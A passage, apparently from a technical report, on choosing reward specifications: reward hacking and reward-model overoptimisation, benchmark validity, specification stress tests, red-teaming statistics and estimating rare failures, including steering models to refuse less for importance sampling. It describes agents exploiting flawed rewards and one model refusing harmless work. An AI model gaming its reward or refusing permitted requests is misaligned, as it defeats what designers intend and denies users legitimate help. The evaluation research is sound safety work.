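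In four of those five cases the drop was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the motorway. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the slip road never reached their destinations. Someone who had tested this reward only with small networks would have had no reason to reject it.

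The type of flaw may matter too. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and only one of these caused a drop. The other five replaced a consideration, left one out, or measured one in only part of the environment, and four of these caused a drop. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and some depend on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, for example, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment.

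#### Over-optimised reward models

Learned reward models show a smoother version of the same effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

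One of their optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original policy, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

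The formula implies that the ranking of two reward models can reverse as optimisation increases. Suppose model A has α = 1 and β = 0.3, and model B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. With 6 responses to choose from, A gives a gold score of 0.69 and B gives 0.64. With 150 responses, A gives 0.80 and B gives 1.00. With 22,000, A gives only 0.30 and B gives 1.05. A designer who compared the two under light optimisation would pick A, which would be the worse choice if they then optimised harder.

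Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model made little difference, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reaching their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that bigger networks did more damage, but the experiments differ in many ways and Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. Both studies give designers a reason to test candidates at the strength of optimisation they plan to use. Designers should also test with the optimisation method they plan to use, since reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement.

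Later work found that the problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, a policy that stays within a KL distance K of the original, and relies on M comparisons, can improve the true reward by at most

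σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The logarithm grows slowly. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit on the improvement by only 37%.

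Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make strong optimisation safe. The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model instead of training policies. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards responses that the original model would almost never write, and those may be harder for a reward model to score.

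The consequences may be worse than a gradual decline. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a theoretical model in which an agent chooses among a very large number of outcomes and has a high probability of performing catastrophically.

### Reward-model benchmarks and trained models

Designers choosing among reward models could avoid many training runs if a benchmark predicted the results. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model ranks a better response above a worse one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the first of these benchmarks, tended to produce worse language models when used in training.

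*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench benchmark, built from 1,865 prompts, most of which had never appeared in public tests. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response among four. The researchers then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Scores on the new benchmark correlated with these results at 0.87, so it is a useful guide for best-of-n sampling.

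The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised that average to about 60, while very poor ones gave worse results. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different line of models than the language model being trained. Results also suffered when the reward model and the language model were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score.

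*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs gaps between them. Suppose a language model writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores the better response 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. With so little variance, the second reward model gives training almost no signal about which response to favour.

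They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, this minimum is about 12 times longer for the second reward model. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would fix the problem. Researchers normally put scores on a common scale anyway, so this wouldn't help a reward model whose large gaps all lie between responses that the language model almost never writes.

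The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so one language model can learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from it. Razin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a proxy with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward. Their theory concerns the speed of learning, however, and a language model can also learn the wrong thing quickly from such a proxy.

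For designers worried about unacceptable behaviour, a larger limitation is what these studies measure. Malik and colleagues report training results as averages over nine tests of skill. If two reward models both bring a language model to an average score of 60, but one of the resulting policies gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, the averages will not show the difference.

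## Specification tests and red-teaming

If a language model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, designers who read 1,000 ordinary conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. They can improve their odds by searching for situations where it happens. When they are choosing among candidate rewards, the most useful situations are those where the candidates lead to different behaviour. Any sensible driving reward makes a car stop at a red light, for example, so watching cars at red lights doesn't help designers choose between two such rewards.

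### Bad rules and broken rules

A system can behave badly because its specification rewards the bad behaviour, or because training failed to produce the behaviour that the specification rewards. Suppose the designers of a health chatbot write a rule that when a user asks how much of a medicine to take, the chatbot should give the adult dose from the package leaflet. If a parent asks about a toddler and gets the adult dose, the chatbot has followed a bad rule. If an adult misspells the name of a medicine and gets the dose for a different one, the chatbot has broken a rule that works for that case.

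Designers would catch the toddler's dose with a specification test, since the chatbot's answer satisfies the rule but isn't what they want. They would catch the misspelling with a robustness test, which checks whether the system satisfies the specification. The two faults need different remedies. Training on misspelled names could stop the chatbot from mixing up medicines, but more training on the dose rule would only make it more reliable at recommending too high a dose for toddlers. Designers can often tell the two faults apart by comparing scores, as they would for a suspected loophole. If the bad behaviour scores at least as high as the behaviour they wanted, the specification is to blame.

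*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into a set of small simulated worlds. Each world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the researchers want. A world poses a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same but the agent still does badly. Researchers can write the performance function for a toy world because they decide what counts as success there. Designers of a real system have no such function, so in a specification test somebody has to judge the system's behaviour.

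The name goes back to Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who used it in a different sense in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. They proposed testing trained models against lists of desired properties, such as safety constraints or consistency with the laws of physics. This is robustness testing, because it takes the listed properties as correct, though they acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

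A deliberate search can find failures that random testing misses or takes much longer to find. Agents that matched human performance on average at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze, and the agents kept failing even after many of its walls were removed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato et al. (2019) tested a simulated humanoid and car. They used related but weaker agents, which fail more often, to learn which situations were dangerous, and found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours instead of days.

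One search method that Kohli and colleagues describe looks for the conditions in which an agent earns the least reward. It would probably never find reward hacking, because an agent that hacks its reward earns a high one, like a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and keeps tipping out its dustbin to collect the same dirt again. To search for faults in the reward itself, designers need another source of information about what they want.

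### Assisted Reward Design

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error tend to discover the situations where it fails by chance. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program meant to find those situations earlier. The program treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true objective, assuming only that the reward works in the environments the designer has already seen.

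The test case is a simulated car that must move into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, and the designer chooses the weights. The features are speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to other cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road.

The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible true weights w*, starting with all of them equally likely. When the designer picks weights for a set of environments, the program assumes that the probability of that choice was proportional to

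exp(β · Σ R*(ξᵢ)),

where ξᵢ is the route the car takes in environment i under the chosen weights, R* is the value of that route under w*, and β says how reliably the designer picks good weights. It then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, so possible true weights that would explain the designer's choice become more probable. If none of the environments contained a cone, weights that penalise closeness to cones and weights that ignore cones explain the choice equally well, and the program remains unsure about cones.

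Next, the program proposes a new environment. It draws a random sample of environments and calculates for each one how much the designer's answer should reduce its uncertainty:

H(w*) now − expected H(w*) after the answer,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For example, suppose the program has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely sets of weights that differ only on cones. The entropy is then one bit. On a road without cones, both sets produce the same route, so the designer's answer would give no information. On a road where a cone stands beside the gap in traffic, the routes differ and the answer could provide the whole bit, so the program proposes that road.

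The designer watches the car in the proposed environment and corrects the weights. The correction can cover all the environments so far, or only the new one to save the designer work. The program then updates its distribution and proposes another environment. To keep the calculation manageable, it looks only one proposal ahead and assumes that the designer's next answer will be exactly right.

#### The driving experiments

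He and Dragan first tried the program with simulated designers whose true reward they had fixed. They compared its proposals with random environments and with the most difficult ones, measuring difficulty by how close the other cars and cones were. Across six starting environments, the program's proposals led to lower regret than either alternative. The car also drove better with the average of the program's distribution than with the designer's latest weights.

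Some of the useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The difficulty measure rates crowded roads as harder, so a designer who tested the hardest cases first would have reached this one late, if at all. Crowded roads also tended to repeat problems the designer had already solved.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for the car. They had no true reward to compare against, so they counted how often the car violated any of seven criteria, such as by colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The program's proposals led to rewards that produced the fewest violations on roads the experts had not seen.

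A simpler approach is to search directly for roads on which the car breaks one of the seven criteria, and He and Dragan note that companies commonly do this. But in several of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the criteria, even though it narrowly avoided a collision in three of them. Tailgating doesn't break any of the criteria either. Braking hard does break the rules of comfortable driving, but it is the right thing to do at the scene of an accident. A list of violations is also an incomplete specification, so a search based on it misses any failures its writers forgot to include.

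The experiments are encouraging but small. The simulated designers chose weights the way the program assumed they would, which gave it an advantage. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the other cars in the simulation drove at constant speed. The method also assumes that some setting of the weights is correct. If nobody has included a feature for cyclists, no setting of the weights can express how the car should treat them. Designers can add a feature later, but the program then has to reinterpret all their earlier choices.

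Computation is a bigger obstacle for systems trained by reinforcement learning. For each proposal, the program works out the best route for every sampled set of weights in every sampled environment, so 100 of each means 10,000 routes. He and Dragan could calculate the routes directly, but with reinforcement learning each might require a training run. Designers with a few finished candidates can use a version that needs less computation. If they have already trained a policy on each of five candidates, they can run all five in 100 environments, for a total of 500 runs, and show people the environments where the policies differ most. With learned reward models, designers can score a large pool of responses and read the pairs that the models rank in opposite orders.

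### Stress tests for written rules

Written rules can also be tested, using requests that set two rules against each other. Several AI companies write long documents of principles for their language models, known as model specifications or constitutions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests designed to expose conflicts in such documents.

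They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's language model Claude had expressed in real conversations. Language models then used 150,000 random pairs of these values to write requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. In further versions, the user leaned strongly towards one of the two values. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

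Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model graded how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve grades for whichever value divided the models more. The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

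They tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, which those models are supposed to follow, to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Three judge models from different companies compared each response with the spec, and the majority decided whether to flag it as non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five |
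|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that violations are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree, counting only scenarios in which the judges flagged all five models. The lower end compares 5.1% with 1.1%, and the upper end compares 9.7% in the most divisive scenarios with 0.7% in the least divisive. The share with at least one flagged model rose by a factor of only 3.4.

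The all-five figure is more informative. When five models give very different answers, we would expect at least one to break a rule. But a wider range of answers should also make it more likely that one is acceptable, so if every answer breaks a rule, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. This was the case in some of the flagged scenarios, where a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering went against the safety principles, and refusing went against the principle of assuming good intentions.

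#### When disagreement does not point to a gap

Even in the most divisive scenarios, about nine times in ten the judges passed at least one of the five answers. Disagreement is therefore a way to choose which scenarios to read, and people still have to work out what caused it. Several causes have nothing to do with unclear rules:

- The models may follow different rules. Disagreement between a Google model and an xAI model says little about OpenAI's document, which is why the comparison within OpenAI is more informative.
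- A model may break a clear rule. Asked whom to vote for, Grok 4 recommended a candidate, which Zhang and colleagues regard as plain misbehaviour.
- Something outside the model may have intervened. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology because of a separate safety filter.
- All the answers may be acceptable. Asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The rules don't distinguish the better refusals from the worse ones, which matters for quality but doesn't put any answer below the line.

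The format of the test can also create disagreement. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to rank 16 values, both in the abstract and through choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. For one large Llama model, allowing these answers raised the correlation between its abstract ranking and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas too lowered many models' correlations to around zero or below. So when two models pick opposite sides of a forced choice, both may be nearly indifferent. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the models answer in free text, but the requests they use still push towards one side or the other.

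Agreement among models doesn't prove that the rules are clear, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the Model Spec also includes a principle of presenting views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Someone who prioritizes factual accuracy could defend the refusal. The Model Spec doesn't resolve this conflict, and a search for disagreement among models would have missed it.

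#### Judges that read the same rules differently

The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. If one judge's objection is enough to flag a response, the share of the most divisive scenarios in which all five models' responses are flagged rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The contrast between divisive and ordinary scenarios is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

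Disagreements between the judges can show designers which sentence of the rules to rewrite. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it for leaving out established science. Because the reward depends on both the rules and how the grader interprets them, designers should use the same graders and scenarios when comparing two rulebooks.

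*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes the routine use of such disputes to revise a constitution. Models from different companies judge real conversations, and when they disagree, people treat the disagreement as a sign of a gap in the rules instead of settling it by vote. A person decides what should change, an AI model drafts the revision and checks it against the rest of the document, and the person accepts or rejects the result. The judges need to come from different companies because models of the same family share biases and may agree only for that reason. The models being tested, however, should share a rulebook, because otherwise differences between them are weak evidence about the rulebook.

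Real conversations have another advantage over invented ones. When Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios, the models' safety measures blocked many requests about biological and chemical dangers, so the collection underrepresents these cases. They are among the cases where a gap in the rules could do the most harm.

### What a red-team success proves

Red-teaming requires only a record of what made the system behave unacceptably, not a theory about where the rules conflict. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe one use of it as an "existence proof". A reproducible failure shows that the policy can fail in that way and what the failure looks like. The designers can then decide whether the failure falls below their minimum standard, whether the specification rewards it, and whether the other candidates share it.

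Testers often also report a success rate, the share of their goals they achieved. This rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, while users choose theirs for other reasons. A model that fails in 60% of red-team tests might fail in one ordinary conversation in a million, or one in a hundred. To estimate that frequency, designers need a stated mix of inputs and a different kind of sampling.

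The success rate also depends on how many times the testers try. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, which is 98% for 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one method that many attempts per goal and its rival only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but they don't show which method was better because the number of attempts differed.

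The choice of goals also affects the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful requests and found some that did not violate the companies' policies on any reasonable reading, such as one asking how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation. A model that answers such requests gets a high failure rate for behaviour its designers may be happy with.

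### Fair comparisons between candidates

Designers who compare candidates by red-teaming should give each one the same number of attempts, the same goals, and testers with the same skill, time and tools. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on what happened in the last, has carried out one trial rather than a hundred. To repeat the trial, another tester has to start from nothing. If one team attacks candidate A, another attacks candidate B, and only A fails, the teams may account for the difference.

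Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when the effort is equal. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is on average

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable responses from the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second. Policies trained on different candidates may well differ in style, for instance in how many disclaimers they add, so designers should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each policy separately.

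A search that finds no fault is informative only if it would have found one that was there. Kaur defines q₁ as the probability that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ as the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. If q₁ stays at 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, they fall only to two thirds. Testers can estimate q₁ by running the search on a model known to have the fault, which designers could produce by training on a reward with a deliberate loophole. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

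#### Carrying tests over

Testers should try every failure they find under one candidate specification on all the others. Otherwise, the list of each candidate's faults partly reflects where testers happened to look. Related systems often share weaknesses, which is why Uesato et al. could use weak agents to find the failures of stronger ones.

A fair comparison tests each candidate on the situations in which the other failed. For example, testers might find 20 situations in which candidate A's policy fails and 20 in which B's fails. A's failures in its own 20 situations don't help compare the two, because the testers kept only situations where it failed. But if B fails in 6 of A's situations and A fails in 15 of B's, then A has most of B's faults as well as many that B doesn't share. A policy that leaves some actions to chance may have failed once by bad luck, so testers should rerun each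 situation several times before exchanging it. The exchange still doesn't show how often either policy fails overall, and the 6 faults that B shares with A could be the most harmful ones.

#### Fresh tests after each revision

After designers change a specification to fix a particular failure, passing the test that exposed it is weak evidence that the wider fault is gone. The makers of the health chatbot could add an exception for toddlers, rerun the parent's question and get the right answer, while the chatbot still gives the full adult dose to a user with kidney disease. They should keep the old test in case a later revision brings the fault back, but they also need new ones. Testers have to search the revised system from the beginning, because the exception may have created new faults. For example, a chatbot that now asks every user's age before giving a dose could delay someone who needs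 an antidote.

If one candidate specification has been revised five times against a set of tests and another never has, comparing them on those tests favours the revised one. Using new tests for both removes that advantage. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, since models and their developers adapt to public ones. On a smaller scale, designers can show some of the failures they find to the people revising the specification and withhold the rest until the revision is finished.

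## How often each candidate fails

Suppose testers have found that a health chatbot sometimes recommends the adult dose of a medicine for a child, whichever of two candidate specifications its designers train it on. The designers now need to know how often each policy makes this mistake. The rate depends on what people use the chatbot for, so the designers have to state a mix of inputs, called the reference distribution, before they can measure it. A red-team success rate doesn't measure how often a policy fails on that mix.

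In an invented example, policy A gives a wrong dose in 10 of every million answers about adults and 2,000 of every million about children. For policy B the figures are 50 and 500. Which policy fails less often depends on how many of the questions are about children:

| Questions about children | A's failures per million | B's failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 55 |
| 10% | 209 | 95 |

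The two policies fail equally often when 2.6% of the questions are about children. A might be better for a general health website, and B for one aimed at parents. If the designers measure the failure rate for each kind of question, they can recompute the overall rate for any mix without running new tests.

The ranking of real models can also depend on which prompts are used to compare them. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts on which its earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unsafe responses to the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate of the same failure fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. Users may have changed what they asked between the two releases, but anyone using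 only the difficult prompts would have expected the rate in ordinary conversations to rise.

Designers also have to say what counts as one use. If conversations average 20 messages, one failure per 100,000 messages is one per 5,000 conversations. A policy that asks many follow-up questions produces more messages per conversation, so its failure rate per message can be lower even if just as many users get a wrong dose.

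### What a clean test shows

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 30 failures per million. If it were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. About 90% of such tests would miss a failure with a true rate of one per million, since (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905. To lower this upper bound to one per million, the designers would need three million clean trials.

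Small failure counts are also a poor basis for ranking candidates. Suppose policy A has no failures in 100,000 trials and policy B has three in as many trials. If their true failure rates were equal, all three failures would still come from the same policy a quarter of the time. The designers would need a split of six to zero before chance became an unlikely explanation, since equal rates would produce six failures from the same policy only about 3% of the time.

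The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent draws from the reference distribution. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each makes 100,000 trials but still covers only 1,000 questions. If the policy always fails on one question in 2,000, the set has a 61% chance of containing no such question, no matter how many times it is repeated. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

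An audit for unknown kinds of failure needs a wider margin than the 3/n rule gives. Williams and colleagues assumed that a new kind of failure had to appear at least ten times for their audit to detect it, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 28.6 per million. The 3/n rule would have given 4.3 per million.

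### Forecasting from near misses

A test that finds no failures doesn't show how close each query came to causing one. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts and a query that fails once in a billion will both look safe if testers ask them once, but the first is much more likely to fail if asked many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures in a much larger set of queries by using each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sampling many responses to the query, or they can compute the probability of one specific harmful response directly from the model.

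Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the straight line

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. They then extend the line to values of n larger than the test. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

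For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved for a tenfold increase in n, and on a straight line it keeps halving. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 reaches 10⁻² and one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. The worst of 100,000 queries would then fail about one time in ten, even though asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures. On the same line, about one query in five million would fail at least half the time.

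The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with deployments 10 to 900 times larger than the test, 72% of forecasts were that close and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors of that size are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny.

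Forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold were better, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of more than 1,000, which suggests that typical queries are of little use for predicting the worst ones.

A designer choosing between candidates mainly needs to rank them correctly. Jones and colleagues tested a similar task, using forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, or 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. Forecasts like these could identify a candidate that is far worse than the others, but would be little help in choosing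 between two that fail at similar rates.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Testers can also measure a rare failure with importance sampling, which makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. They build a less safe version of the model, sample responses from it, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of responses sampled.

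Suppose that only two of the answers a chatbot could write to some question are harmful. It writes answer X with probability 0.0001 and answer Y with probability 0.00002, so its true failure rate is 120 per million. A less safe version writes X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.1. In 1,000 answers from the less safe version, testers get about 200 copies of X and 100 of Y. Each X has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and each Y has a weight of 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002. The estimate is

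(200 × 0.0005 + 100 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00012,

which is correct. If the testers had sampled 1,000 answers from the chatbot itself, they would have had an 89% chance of seeing no failure at all. They don't need to know the failure rate in advance, because they can compute the probability of any particular answer from each model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates the less safe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. On 313 harmful queries, the paper's estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

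A model's apparent safety also depends on how many times testers ask. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful responses to fewer queries than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the order reversed after 1,000 attempts per query. After 10,000 attempts, the Llama model had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the queries and the Qwen model to 64%. The number of attempts that matters to designers depends on whether their users ask once or can keep trying.

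Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make the less safe version by changing the model's weights. Their method doesn't need examples of the failure, which may be impossible to collect if the failure is rare enough. They tested it on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the compute used for training. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

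The method is unreliable when the less safe model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the chatbot also writes a third harmful answer, Z, with probability 0.0003, but the less safe version writes it with probability only 0.0001. The true failure rate is now 420 per million. Nine times out of ten, 1,000 samples contain no Z, and the estimate stays at about 120. If Z appears once, its weight is 3 and the estimate jumps to 3,120. The estimates would average to the right value over many repetitions, but each one is badly wrong. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. Long outputs also make the weights unstable, because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the two models multiply.

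Designers who compare candidates this way need a less safe version of each policy. If that version misses many of the ways the policy fails, the policy will usually look safer than it is.

### Using the same artificial prompts for every policy

Importance sampling over responses gives a failure rate for one prompt at a time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure failures over an exactly defined distribution of prompts. They generate each 40-token prompt from 200 random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small language model. Anyone can reproduce this distribution and use it to test every model under comparison.

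The researchers estimate the rate of rare failures in stages. For responses that run on too long, they send the model 1,000 prompts and keep the tenth with the longest responses. They make small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose responses are at least as long, keep the top tenth again, and continue until enough responses reach the length that counts as a failure. Each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs for the first three stages were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 335 per million. This took 3,700 prompts, which would have produced only about one such response if sampled directly.

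Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changes the distribution, and therefore the estimated failure rates. With one small model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of heavy repetition, at 5.7% and 5.0% of prompts. With another, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference. For some models, the estimate changed by as much as a factor of 100.

Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled measurements, not estimates of how often users would see the failure. The prompts are nearly random strings of tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They checked the method's accuracy only where direct sampling was feasible, so its estimates for much rarer failures are untested. The method could still help designers rank candidates by how they handle strange inputs, particularly if the ranking stays the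 same under several distributions.

### Replaying real conversations

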